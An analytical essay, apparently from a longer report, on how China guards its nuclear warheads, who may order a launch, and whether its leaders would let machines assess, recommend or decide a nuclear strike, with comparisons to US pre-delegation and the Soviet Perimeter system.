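# China's control of its nuclear warheads and of the decision to launch them

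## Custody, launch authority and the role of machines

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the latest in a series from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that it now has about 620 warheads. China stores nearly all of them apart from the missiles that would carry them, and its rules reserve the decision to use them to the top leadership of the Communist Party. In November 2024 Xi Jinping, China's leader, and Joe Biden, then president of the United States, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These custody arrangements and the 2024 statement could be signs that China's government would be slow to hand military decisions to machines. How strong those signs are depends on what a launch involves and which parts of it a machine might take over.

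The Central Military Commission (CMC) is the Party body that commands China's armed forces. Xi chairs it, and since he purged two top generals it has had only one other member, General Zhang Shengmin, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). The Rocket Force, called the Second Artillery until the end of 2015, operates the land-based missiles, and one of its organizations, Base 67, looks after the central stockpile of warheads. The navy runs the missile submarines. The CMC commands the Rocket Force directly but sends orders to the other services through regional commands, according to Cunningham's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (2019), which draws on Chinese military textbooks, histories and newspapers.

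Under its declared policy of no first use, China promises never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. Its latest report to the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), repeats the pledge, which none of the treaty's other four nuclear-weapon states has made. A force that only retaliates has to survive an attack, but it does not have to fire in the first few minutes. Outsiders disagree about how firm the promise is. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said in private that China might use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces, but they find little evidence that the government has departed from the policy.

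### From warning to launch

To respond to an attack with nuclear weapons, a country has to detect the attack, assess it, decide what to do, transmit and authenticate an order, mate warheads to missiles if it stores them apart, and fire.

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), first set out to detect nuclear explosions, and started building a network to do so in 1974. The PLA's official glossary lists seismic waves, infrasound, electromagnetic pulse and radiation among the means of detection. Such a network suits a country that plans to absorb a first strike. Ground radars can now also detect incoming missiles, but they give little warning. In 2019 Cunningham thought a working system of early-warning satellites was about a decade away. The Pentagon said China probably had five such satellites by early 2025, so the system will probably be ready sooner than Cunningham expected.

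Assessment means working out whether the signal is real, who fired and at what. According to Cunningham, the decision then belongs to the leaders on the CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body. They must authorize any increase in the alert level and any use of nuclear weapons. Their order would probably travel from the CMC's joint operations centre to Rocket Force headquarters, then to a missile base and on down to a launch company, although headquarters can skip levels. Radio, cable and satellite links back one another up. If a unit loses all of them, officers may carry the order to it in person.

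Whoever receives the order has to authenticate it, or check that it is genuine. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux 2023) quotes the scholars John Lewis and Xue Litai, who wrote that a launch aborts automatically if any step breaks the verification rules. For a force like China's, the next step is mating, which means fitting a warhead to its missile. Analysts call a force de-mated when it stores the two apart.

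The steps need not run in exactly this order. Kristensen and colleagues describe six alert stages: day-to-day readiness, three rising classes of preparation, a preparatory order with precise timings, and the CMC's formal order to launch. Somewhere along that ladder the warheads have to reach the missiles, and specialists differ on when. Kristensen and colleagues expect any nuclear attack to follow a period of rising tension, which would leave time for mating beforehand. The political scientist Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, thinks China might hold off even deep into a war, and points to reports that its crews practise mating and release as though a nuclear strike had already hit them. ("NC3" is the trade's abbreviation for nuclear command, control and communications.)

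Launch on warning means firing after sensors indicate an incoming attack but before it lands. This would leave China no time to fetch warheads and only minutes to assess the warning and decide whether to launch. A fast machine looks most attractive for those two tasks.

### Custody, authority and the ability to fire

Custody is physical possession of a warhead. Authority is the right to order its use. Technical ability is the means to set it off, which requires a complete, mated weapon and any code that unlocks it. Much confusion about China comes from treating evidence about one of these as evidence about another.

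In practice, custody of a nuclear weapon, the ability to fire it and the authority to fire it can be separate. A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a warhead that allows only a limited number of tries, so a soldier can have custody of a locked weapon and be unable to fire it. Narang stresses that the lock provides a delay, since someone with enough time might get round it. The crew of a British Trident submarine has both custody and the ability to launch, even if contact with London fails, because everything needed for a launch is on board, but this does not settle whether the crew is authorised to launch.

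In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions that let the US armed forces use nuclear weapons when time "clearly does not permit" a decision by the president. Up to seven senior commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, according to Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. They point out that commanders who are given authority in advance must also be given the ability to use it. Because the arrangement exists for when nobody can reach the president, the weapons cannot have locks that need a code from the president. The commander must also be able to issue an order that everyone further down will accept as genuine, so an improper order would look genuine too.

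In peacetime, a Chinese missile brigade has missiles but, by most accounts, no warheads, and it has no authority to use them. Submarines may be an exception. Some American officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that Chinese submarines carry warheads on patrol, but nobody has confirmed this.

China probably has coded locks as well, though the evidence is thin. In the 1990s scientists from its weapons laboratories asked the United States for help with them and got none, and Cunningham infers that China then developed its own, perhaps with Russian assistance. Locks would have made it unnecessary to store warheads separately from missiles to prevent misuse. China kept doing so anyway, although it made the force somewhat less likely to survive a first strike. Because that choice gave up something of military value, it is better evidence of the leadership's priorities than a declaration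 would be.

### The always/never problem

A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when it orders their use and never to go off without that order. Measures that help with one aim tend to hurt the other. The political scientist Peter Feaver described this always/never problem in *Guarding the guardians* (1992), a history of who had custody of American warheads.

The lids on some of China's missile silos are an example of an "always" failure. In early 2024, news reports disclosed an American intelligence finding that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work well enough for an effective launch. An order to fire the missiles in those silos might have had no effect. That spring, Kristensen and colleagues saw covers go up over more than 30 silos in one field, which they link to lid repairs.

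"Never" failures include accidents, such as a launch caused by faulty design or sloppy handling, and unauthorized use, where someone with a working weapon fires it without an order. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the American bomber force, came close to promising unauthorized use in 1957, when he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. He had earlier argued that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington, and he later believed he had that power. The strike he described to the commission went well beyond that, since Washington would still have been standing. He never carried out such a strike.

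Some governments settle the problem with assertive control, which prevents anyone below the top leadership from using nuclear weapons without an order. If the leaders die or communications are cut, the force "fails safe", meaning it does not launch. Other governments use delegative control, which lets lower commanders use the weapons in some circumstances. Such a force "fails deadly", meaning it can still retaliate if the leadership is lost.

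Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, treated assertive and delegative control as the two ends of a spectrum. His later essay also distinguishes governments by when they give the military the ability to use nuclear weapons, which every government must do at some point because military personnel have to fire them. A delegative state does so in peacetime. On his reading, Russia and North Korea would do so early in a crisis, which he calls conditional control, while China would wait until late. Narang reached the same view in 2019 and put China at the opposite end of the scale from the United States, since it would probably give missile units the ability to fire only together with the order to do so.

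That agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Arceneaux's paragraph on China relies on Cunningham, and both rely on a 2010 study of warhead storage by the analyst Mark Stokes. Kristensen and colleagues warn of this problem in research on Chinese forces, where estimates build on one another until a guess looks like a consensus. The official Chinese description is at least consistent with these accounts. It calls nuclear command "highly centralized" and says the alert level rises only on the CMC's order.

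### Where a machine could enter

A machine could take part in the launch sequence at five points. The table compares each with the literal meaning of the words Xi and Biden affirmed, "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

| Place | What a machine might do | Do the words cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Spot a launch or a blast and track what follows | No |
| Assessment | Judge whether the attack is real and who is behind it | No |
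| Recommendation | Rank the possible replies for the leader | No |
| Decision | Choose to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Execution | Relay and check the order, prepare the missile, fire | Only in that a human decision must come first |

American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*), and AI could change how the results reach the people in charge. China has been automating its own nuclear command for decades. After 1973 its leaders assigned the missile force to develop an automated command system for later use across the PLA. A test launch in October 1985 included a trial of a microcomputer that relayed the commander's instructions in Chinese characters, and by about 1998 the network had reached every missile unit. Cunningham lists its functions as sending commands, fusing intelligence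 and monitoring launches as they happen. "Automated" here means something like "networked", since commanders still issue the orders.

The important distinction is between decision support, in which software detects, sorts or recommends while a person decides, and an autonomous decision, in which a machine decides to use force and does so without a person approving that use.

Two cases are hard to classify. In the first, a leader has four minutes, a screen showing an attack with high confidence, and a single recommended reply. A human makes the decision, so the affirmation holds, but most of the judgment has happened in the software. In the second, leaders order in advance that missiles should fire if sensors register nuclear explosions in Beijing and contact with the CMC is lost. This resembles Eisenhower's instructions, with a machine in place of the general. By the definition above, the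 decision to launch would be autonomous because nobody would have approved that particular launch, although the leaders could say that humans made the decision when they wrote the rule.

As long as China stores its warheads in tunnels far from their missiles, an autonomous nuclear launch is physically impossible, whatever the country's leaders think of AI. This barrier weakens with every warhead that China mounts on a missile in peacetime. Separate storage is only weak evidence of the leaders' views on AI, because China adopted it to prevent accidents and unauthorized launches by people, before anyone seriously considered giving the decision to a machine.

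### What would count as tolerance

"Tolerance for autonomous decision-making" could refer to nuclear launch, to large conventional strikes or to single engagements, and each needs its own test.

A rule or device that allowed missiles to fire on sensor data alone would be evidence that Beijing would let a machine start a nuclear strike without a leader's approval. Regulations requiring an order from the Central Military Commission at every stage would be evidence against this, as would keeping warheads in storage well into a crisis. Missiles on high alert would prove little either way, because a country can keep its missiles ready and still wait for a human order.

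In the conventional version, software chooses the targets and timing of an attack such as a missile salvo against an enemy's airfields. A single engagement is smaller, such as a drone picking out and attacking a vehicle, or an air-defence battery firing at an incoming missile. The useful evidence here is what China builds, buys and exercises with, and whether its rules require a person to approve each attack.

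China's rules on who or what may fire one type of weapon may not apply to another. It already commands its conventional and nuclear missiles differently. Cunningham reports that regional commanders may direct conventional missile units, but only the CMC may direct nuclear ones. The United States has drawn distinctions even among nuclear weapons. Feaver and Geers judge that the case for giving commanders authority in advance was much stronger for nuclear-tipped air-defence missiles than for offensive weapons, because defenders had very little time and a mistaken shot was less likely to start a war. The same two considerations could lead Beijing to treat some of its weapons differently from others. It might, for example, let a machine shoot down a drone even if it would never let one launch a nuclear missile.

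Large conventional strikes are the hardest to classify. The DF-26, an intermediate-range missile that China has in growing numbers, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an enemy that saw one launched might not know whether China had ordered a conventional or a nuclear strike.

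## Theory: would a leader who distrusts officers also distrust machines?

Most theory about the control of nuclear weapons concerns how much leaders trust their officers. Two of the most widely used accounts, one by Peter Feaver and one by Vipin Narang, suggest that China would keep tight central control. Neither explains whether a leader who keeps such control would trust a machine. That depends on what he fears when he keeps warheads away from his own missile crews.

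### Why some leaders delegate and others do not

Feaver set out his explanation in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992). Reliable information about new nuclear states was scarce, so he reasoned from general principles and left the testing for later. He expected leaders to delegate more under time pressure, because if an enemy could destroy the weapons or kill the leaders before they responded, lower commanders may have to act without the leaders. He also expected political leaders to delegate more when their relations with the armed forces were more stable.

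Feaver defines civil-military relations as stable when a strong military has a good deal of autonomy and stays out of politics, a definition Arceneaux quotes in a 2015 paper that tests the theory. Relations are volatile if the country has a history of coups, or if its leaders have politicized the military by taking extraordinary measures to control it. The PLA fits the description of a politicized military because it is the army of the Communist Party and Xi has removed many of its senior commanders. Feaver's theory therefore implies assertive control in China, unless time pressure grows strong enough to outweigh the leadership's distrust.

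The theory fit poorly when Arceneaux applied it to South Asia. India disperses its warhead components among civilian agencies, and arming a weapon takes two codes entered at the same time. The theory predicts that India would delegate, because nobody has attempted a coup there since independence in 1947, even after its humiliating defeat by China in 1962. Arceneaux classed Pakistan as strongly delegative, although the theory predicts assertive control because the country has spent most of its nuclear history under military rule. He explains this result by arguing that a military with political power can write the rules to suit itself.

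The Pakistani result only slightly weakens the prediction for China. Pakistan's generals were often the government, so there was no separate leader to distrust them, whereas Xi is a party politician with more power than his generals. Narang also thinks that Pakistan, contrary to the usual view, keeps tight control in peacetime and loosens it early in a crisis. India is a bigger problem for the theory, because its leaders had less reason to fear their officers than Pakistan's did but still kept the warheads from them. Separate storage alone therefore does not show that a leader distrusts his officers.

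*Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* (Arceneaux 2021) replaces Feaver's two factors with three questions. The first two are whether the country has a nearby enemy with much stronger conventional forces, and whether the regime faces threats at home, such as a coup or an armed rebellion. If the answer to both is no, the third is how much autonomy the military has. A country that faces only the foreign threat delegates control in peacetime. One that faces both threats keeps central control in peacetime and delegates early in a crisis. One that faces only the domestic threat keeps central control until late in a crisis. Its leader thereby denies rivals a share of the arsenal's power, gains a symbol of his own authority, and keeps the weapons away from people who might use them against him.

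China today seems to belong among the countries that delegate late. An enemy counts as "nearby" only if it has a short distance and passable ground to cross, and the United States would have to cross an ocean. This classification is debatable, since the United States has forces in Japan and might fight China over Taiwan. The 1970s are a bigger problem for the theory. China then faced large Soviet forces across a land border, so it should have planned to delegate early, but according to Narang it has kept its land-based missiles under tight central control for most of its nuclear history.

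Narang's own explanation of command arrangements starts with a country's nuclear strategy. His book *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014) sorts the smaller nuclear powers into three groups, using definitions quoted in a review for the Arms Control Association. A country with a catalytic strategy tries to bring in a superpower on its side. Under assured retaliation, a country threatens certain nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack. Under asymmetric escalation, it threatens to use nuclear weapons first, in response to a conventional attack. Battlefield weapons meant to stop an invasion are useless if their crews are waiting for a code from a capital they can no longer reach, so a country that relies on them has to delegate launch authority early, while one that plans only to retaliate can wait.

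The blog Arms Control Wonk (2015) summarizes how Narang thinks countries arrive at these strategies. A country with a reliable patron may choose the catalytic strategy. Assured retaliation suits a country that is confident in its conventional forces and whose political leaders firmly control the military. Asymmetric escalation suits a country with weak conventional forces whose military has great influence. According to MIT News (2014), Narang puts China, along with India, under assured retaliation.

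In his 2019 essay, Narang gives two reasons why China would delegate so late. The first is that it faces no severe conventional threat to its existence. The second, which he offers only as a possibility, is that relations between the Party and the military make its leaders reluctant to delegate. This second reason is slightly circular as evidence, because firm political control of the military is one of the things that leads a country to assured retaliation in the first place. Narang adds that a country that delegates at the last moment needs communications that still work after a nuclear strike, which he thinks takes as much investment as the American system of delegating safely in peacetime.

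All of this assumes that China can safely wait. Cunningham and Fravel warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015) that threats to China's ability to retaliate could push it to build a larger force under the same strategy or to change strategy, for instance by adopting launch on warning.

### Why distrust leads to separate storage

Economists call a person who needs someone else to act for him a principal, and the person who acts an agent. The principal has a problem when the agent wants something different and the principal cannot see what he is doing. Applied to nuclear weapons, the argument runs like this:

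1. The leader cannot guard, move and fire the weapons himself, so he depends on officers.
2. The officers may want different things from him. Militaries tend to prefer offensive plans and freedom from supervision, as Arceneaux notes, and a few officers may want to overthrow the leader.
3. The leader cannot tell which officers would obey him in a war. Good behaviour in peacetime is poor evidence, because a disloyal officer has every reason to behave well until his moment comes.
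4. Punishing people afterwards, the usual remedy, is little help. One unordered launch could start a nuclear war, and a successful coup leaves nobody to do the punishing.
5. The leader therefore limits what officers are able to do. He reserves the decision to launch, and he gives the warheads or the codes to a different organization from the one that has the missiles, so that no single group can fire.

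The drawback is that the force would not launch if the leader were killed or cut off, even if its officers were loyal. How serious this seems to the leader depends on how likely he thinks either event is, so Feaver's time pressure matters here too.

The Soviet Communist Party insisted on central control but was willing to leave complete weapons with its missile crews. According to Podvig (2025), specialist units fitted the warhead once a missile was in its silo and then handed the armed missile over to its crew. The launch order still had to come from the General Staff, but after the handover the warhead was no longer kept apart from the missile.

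### Two opposite conclusions about machines

One conclusion is that a leader who distrusts his officers would not trust a machine either. He cannot see inside complicated software, and he cannot test it in a real nuclear war. He would also still depend on people he distrusts, because someone has to write the program, maintain the sensors and install the updates. Software also fails in unexpected ways. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, give the example of eight F-22 fighters that crossed the international date line in 2007 and lost navigation and some of their communications because of a software fault. They also point out that an enemy can fool a machine-learning system with false data, or corrupt the data it learns from.

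They judged such systems too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. AI has improved greatly since 2019, so that judgment needs revisiting. But there is still hardly any real data on nuclear war for a system to learn from, which was one of their reasons. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) also records this objection.

A leader who distrusts officers may still have good reasons to accept automation. Older automated systems follow if-then rules that an engineer can read line by line, while a leader cannot read an officer's intentions that way. He can also leave the system switched off until a crisis, so that he runs the risk of a malfunction for days instead of decades.

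Distrust of machines can also wear off. In experiments that Horowitz and colleagues describe, people chose human forecasters over an algorithm even after watching the algorithm do better. But once people trust a system, they often stop checking it, a tendency known as automation bias. In 2003 American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say over firing, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. A leader who insisted on making every nuclear decision himself could also stop checking the systems he relied on.

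The KGB used a computer program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and to warn when the Soviet Union would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to feed it reports that matched what Soviet leaders already feared, and its output reinforced those fears. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the leaders may have found the numbers especially convincing because so many of them had trained as engineers. A leader who turns to a computer because he doubts what his officials tell him may therefore still be relying on their reports, because the computer's output is based on them.

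A suspicious leader might instead welcome machines because they remove disloyal people from the chain. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that automation could let a government keep its nuclear weapons in the hands of a few people it trusts, which could appeal to a regime that fears a coup or interference by its military elite. They mention this only once, in an introductory passage about uncrewed aircraft and other vehicles that could carry nuclear weapons, and do not develop it. In their main argument about who will automate, they expect a country to accept riskier automation if it fears that it could not retaliate after a first strike, whatever it thinks of its officers.

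Americans have argued for automation without fearing a coup. *Out of the Loop Again* quotes Lowther and McGiffin, who wrote in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI to keep its deterrent credible. So even if China automated, that would not show that distrust of officers was the reason.

There are also reasons to doubt that machines solve the problem of disloyalty. Automation reduces the number of people a leader must trust, but each of them can do more damage. A disloyal engineer might be able to disable or misdirect much of a force, while a disloyal brigade commander would control only his own missiles. An uncrewed bomber has nobody on board to shut it down if something goes wrong. The United States lost a stealth drone over Iran in 2011, and Iran recovered it. A leader who keeps his warheads in storage already has strong protection against disloyal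 crews without relying on a computer.

Separating the decision to launch from its execution resolves much of the disagreement. A leader who distrusts his officers has a good reason to automate execution, because fewer people can refuse his order or send a false one if it goes straight to the missiles. China's automated command network, which carries orders and monitors launches, is compatible with this motive. But distrust of officers gives a leader no reason to let a machine choose whether to fire, because he would be giving up the decision he is trying to protect.

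The exception is a leader who expects to be dead or unreachable when the decision has to be made. He can leave it to officers or to a machine, or accept that there may be no retaliation. Narang thinks North Korea's Kim Jong Un is in roughly this position, because his communications are poor and he might lose contact with his missile forces very early in a war. Narang says it would therefore not be irrational for Kim to delegate rapidly or to set up a "dead hand", a system that retaliates after the leadership has gone. If Kim also distrusted his officers, that would be a reason to prefer the dead hand to delegation.

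### What the Soviet Union automated

The Soviet Union is the only country known to have worked seriously on a dead hand, a system for retaliating after a strike has wiped out the country's leadership. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair revealed the Soviet system, called Perimeter, in a *New York Times* article, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993). He wrote that the Soviets were exercising the system, devised in the 1970s, when they fired two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked the launches, which looked like an ordinary test. Blair said the system could launch thousands of warheads automatically.

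Later accounts have people in it. According to Horowitz and colleagues, who draw on interviews with former Soviet officers, Perimeter was meant to work as follows:

1. The system stayed inactive until someone activated it in a crisis.
2. Sensors for light, radiation, ground tremors and pressure looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they registered one, the system checked whether it still had contact with the General Staff.
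4. If no order to halt came within a set time, somewhere between about 15 minutes and an hour, launch authority passed to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. If those officers decided to go ahead, they fired command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to missiles in their silos.

The version with duty officers is probably closer to the truth than Blair's summary. One of Blair's informants was Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet missile officer, and a tribute to him in West Hawaii Today (2012) calls the system "quasi-automatic". There is also some doubt about whether it entered service. A few former officials said the Soviets investigated a dead hand but never deployed one, though they may have meant a fully automatic version. Several others said Perimeter was active but were vague about how much of it was automated.

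If the duty officers did make the final decision, a launch through Perimeter would not have been autonomous. Machines did the sensing, checked the communications, tracked the time, transferred the authority and relayed the codes, but people switched the system on and chose whether to fire. This arrangement was close to Eisenhower's advance instructions to his commanders, except that a machine determined when the authority took effect. Feaver and Geers also compare the "automaticity" of American pre-delegation to the Soviet Dead Hand.

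Perimeter offered Moscow assured retaliation, because a strike on the leadership would no longer prevent a launch. It also suited central control, because the codes would go directly to the silos, bypassing the normal chain of command, so the leadership did not have to give dozens of commanders standing permission to fire. The duty officers gained launch authority only after explosions and a loss of contact, and a surviving General Staff could stop the process.

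The Soviet dead hand also gave leaders a reason to wait. According to former Soviet officers, its purpose was to influence the leadership in Moscow. If a warning was ambiguous, Soviet leaders would feel less pressure to fire before they lost their weapons, because they knew that retaliation would follow even if they died. Yarynich thought it "utter stupidity" to keep the system secret, because a dead hand can deter only an enemy who knows about it.

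Perimeter therefore counts against the idea that a government obsessed with central control will refuse automation. It is much weaker evidence that distrust of officers causes automation. Former officers said its purpose was to protect against a surprise attack, and none of these accounts mentions a coup. The Soviets also apparently still wanted a person at the last step.

How much safety that person would have added is uncertain. *False Alarms, True Dangers?* (2016), a RAND paper by Anthony Barrett, lists a false indication of attack from Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, among three main ways an accidental nuclear war between Russia and the United States could begin. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the watch officer at a Soviet early-warning centre in 1983, offers a hopeful precedent. His satellite system reported five American missiles with the "highest" confidence, but he put the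 odds of a real attack at about even and correctly reported a malfunction. The Patriot crews in Iraq, by contrast, trusted their system when it was wrong. An officer in Perimeter's bunker would probably have had a harder task than Petrov, since by then he would have lost contact with the people who could tell him the alarm was false.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and such a system can be useful without being public, so the lack of an announcement from China is weak evidence about whether it has one. The physical requirements are better evidence. Perimeter needed missiles that already carried their warheads and could accept a launch code from a passing rocket, so it could not have worked with missiles whose warheads were stored separately.

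### Four arrangements compared

The table grades four arrangements during a severe crisis or war. "Automatic retaliation" means a system in which no person takes the last step, which makes it more automated than Perimeter probably was. An "order" includes instructions the leadership gave in advance. The grades are rough judgments that start from Arceneaux's 2021 comparison, in which the main danger of assertive control is the loss of the leadership and the main danger of delegation is accidental or unauthorized use.

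| Arrangement | Unordered launch by people | Failure to carry out an order | Launch through machine error |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-mated warheads | Low: several organizations would have to collude | High: an attack could cut off the stores, the roads or the leaders | Very low: no missile is complete |
| Ready weapons with central codes | Low to medium: crews have whole weapons, and locks only delay them | Medium: the code still has to arrive | Low to medium: a false alarm could lead to a launch within minutes |
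| Pre-delegated commanders | High: a commander can fire without a code from the leader | Low: commanders need no contact with the capital | Medium: an isolated commander may believe a false alarm |
| Automatic retaliation | Low: few people can interfere, although an engineer might | Low to medium: it works without leaders, but nobody can test it fully | High: nobody checks what the sensors report |

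De-mated warheads, which are stored apart from their missiles, give the best protection against both kinds of unwanted launch but the least assurance of retaliation. A leader who chooses them accepts some risk of being unable to fire back. As long as he accepts that risk, automatic retaliation offers him little, because it would reduce that risk but add a new risk of unwanted launch.

If he stops thinking so, ready weapons with central codes would be a more obvious next step than a dead hand. They would remove the delay of fetching warheads and keep the final decision with him. He would go further only if he expected to die or lose contact before he could send the code. He would then choose between giving commanders launch authority in advance and automating retaliation, depending on whether he was more afraid of his generals or of a faulty sensor. A system like Perimeter is a compromise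 between the two, because it limits when officers can fire but keeps someone in place who might notice that the sensors are wrong.

A force that stores its warheads apart from its missiles has to bring them together at some point, and an enemy might see that as preparation for an attack and strike first. The table does not cover this danger. Arceneaux raises it about countries that delegate early in a crisis, and he argued in a 2023 essay that such arrangements make nuclear use more likely even if neither side has crossed a recognized red line. China avoids some of the risk if it does wait until late in a crisis, but its convoys would then have to move while under attack.

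For China, then, distrust of officers matters less than how vulnerable the leaders think they are. Xi has shown plenty of distrust, and by itself that gives him reason to keep warheads locked up and to automate the transmission of his orders. It would give him reason to build a system like Perimeter only if he also came to believe that an enemy could kill the leadership or cut it off at the start of a war. China's larger arsenal makes it harder for an attacker to destroy all of the weapons, but it does much less to protect the leaders in Beijing or their links to the missile bases.

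## Who may order a launch: regulations, manuals and dismissed commanders

China has not published its rules for ordering a nuclear strike. Cunningham describes the legal framework as unknown, and she found that the PLA's reference books define nuclear command systems only in general terms. Outsiders therefore rely on a later Chinese history's description of regulations from 1967, a textbook for missile officers, a few official statements, and Xi's dismissal of commanders who would have passed on his orders.

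### The 1967 regulations

China established the Second Artillery in 1966. The following year the CMC adopted temporary regulations that defined the force's main tasks and who would command it, according to Wikipedia's *People's Liberation Army Rocket Force*. The regulations gave the CMC direct control over how the new force grew, where it deployed and what it did, and the CMC has kept that control ever since.

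The force took much longer to become able to work that way. The Cultural Revolution, which Mao Zedong launched in 1966 and which lasted until 1976, delayed the command system that the regulations required. According to Cunningham, Chinese strategists and missile officers generally agree that the Second Artillery could not launch nuclear weapons independently of the rest of the PLA until 1984. So for 17 years the regulations described an intention more than a working system, and the same may be true of later Chinese documents.

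Rival groups of communists may also have tried to seize nuclear weapons in Qinghai and Xinjiang, in western China, during the Cultural Revolution. The claim comes from Mark Stokes's 2010 study of warhead storage, as summarized by The Washington Times (2010). The newspaper does not identify the groups or say how close they came. It places the attempts in the 1970s, although the worst factional fighting came in 1967 and 1968. If the newspaper's date is right, the attempts came too late to have prompted the regulations, which a raid in early 1967 could have done.

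China built its early bombs at a plant in Qinghai and tested them in Xinjiang, so the targets were probably weapons-industry sites and not missile units. Cunningham's survey includes only one incident, a nuclear alert in 1969, and does not mention the raids. She was looking for incidents in the command system, so leaving them out doesn't mean she rejects the story, but it still rests on one study. The story is plausible, and the raids would have given Chinese leaders a vivid reason to guard their warheads closely. But the regulations can be explained without them, because Chinese leaders have also kept strict control of their non-nuclear strategic weapons.

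There is better evidence for the 1969 alert. China and the Soviet Union had fought on their border that spring, and in August the Soviet Union made nuclear threats. On 17 October Marshal Lin Biao, Mao's chosen successor, put the PLA on alert and sent China's leaders to different parts of the country. His "No. 1 Order" put the young missile force on alert for the first and only time, and John Lewis and Xue Litai say it covered the force explicitly. The scholar Wu Riqiang points out that China's missile at the time, the DF-2, could not reach a Soviet city.

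Lin's intentions are still unclear. He was a vice-chairman of the CMC and was running the PLA at the time, so this was not a mutiny. But the episode suggests that an order from the CMC can in practice come from whoever is running it.

### From the CMC to the launch unit

The 1967 regulations set up three levels below the CMC: Second Artillery headquarters, the missile base and the missile battalion. By 2004 there was a fourth, the launch company. Cunningham takes this from *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a textbook for missile officers edited by Yu Jixun and published that year by a PLA press. There are now brigades between the bases and the battalions.

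Each extra level of command adds people who could delay, garble or refuse an order. The automated command network partly offsets this by letting headquarters skip levels. The textbook's stated purpose for this is to keep command of missile units after an attack on their base, but it would work equally well for bypassing a base commander whom Beijing did not trust.

The network also gives distant commanders live video and sound of launch preparations, along with intelligence, maps and weather data. Newspaper reports from 2014 describe brigade headquarters with four separate computer networks, one only for command. Communications troops practised setting up telephone, video and command links in the field within 30 minutes, and switching between satellite, wireless and cable if an enemy jammed them.

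Much less is public about how a crew checks that an order is genuine. Lewis and Xue write that a launch aborts if any step breaks the verification rules, which is about as specific as the public record gets. Cunningham found very little on either the technical devices or the personnel procedures that prevent unauthorized use. An order is probably hardest to verify when an officer delivers it in person to a cut-off unit, since nobody there can contact Beijing to confirm it. The officer presumably has to bring a code or other proof, but no public source describes one.

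There is one hint that some checks have become looser. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a director at the Rocket Force's equipment research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. The praise appeared in November 2025, a month after the Party expelled the Rocket Force's commander. The measures could have been anything from rules about office computers to checks on launch orders. If they were checks on launch orders, the Rocket Force was giving up some protection against unauthorized use to gain speed, at a time when Xi had good reason to worry about its officers.

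Cunningham describes three alert levels: peacetime, preparing to carry out launch orders, and ready to carry them out. Kristensen and colleagues give a more detailed sequence of six stages. In the fourth, designated base commanders receive authority to launch nuclear weapons once a formal order arrives from the CMC. This authority has no effect until the order comes, so the commanders still cannot decide to launch, though the stage could easily be mistaken for delegation. Granting the authority early means that some of the preparation happens before the final decision, which seems to conflict with Narang's view that units would get the ability to fire only together with the order. Both could be right if the formal order includes a code that the commanders do not already have.

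In March 2024 the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank, published a study of Chinese nuclear command that drew on Chinese documents, declassified American intelligence and satellite images. According to The Washington Times (2024), it found that the PLA's regional commands are probably not in the chain of command for nuclear strikes, which agrees with Cunningham. It also found that the Rocket Force generally only advises on nuclear targets. A "Supreme Command" under Xi, inside the CMC's joint operations centre, chooses them, so missile commanders have little say over targets and none over whether to fire.

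Cunningham thought in 2019 that the command systems for China's nuclear and conventional units were becoming more separate, though she warned that this was hard to confirm. The institute, by contrast, found nuclear and conventional forces mixed within some units, and brigades that rehearsed conventional strikes immediately followed by nuclear ones. The crew of such a brigade might take conventional orders from a regional command and nuclear orders from the CMC, perhaps on the same day. Tight control over nuclear launch then depends both on who has the warheads and on whether the crew can tell the two kinds of order apart under fire.

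### Could Xi decide alone?

Cunningham cites one page of a 2015 book for the rule that the CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee must both authorize nuclear use. The book, on the Party's thinking about defence and military reform, was published by the press of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute. It is good evidence of the principle the PLA teaches, but much weaker evidence of the procedure staff officers would follow in an emergency, and it predates the purges.

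Official statements mention only the CMC. China's April 2026 report to the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, calls the command process "lean and efficient" and promises strict execution of the CMC's orders. The Washington Times, reporting on the institute's study, says that the CMC has sole authority to launch and that Xi has the ultimate authority. These accounts may not rule out a role for the Standing Committee. It could take the political decision and the CMC could then turn it into a military order, and a description of military command would naturally leave out the first step.

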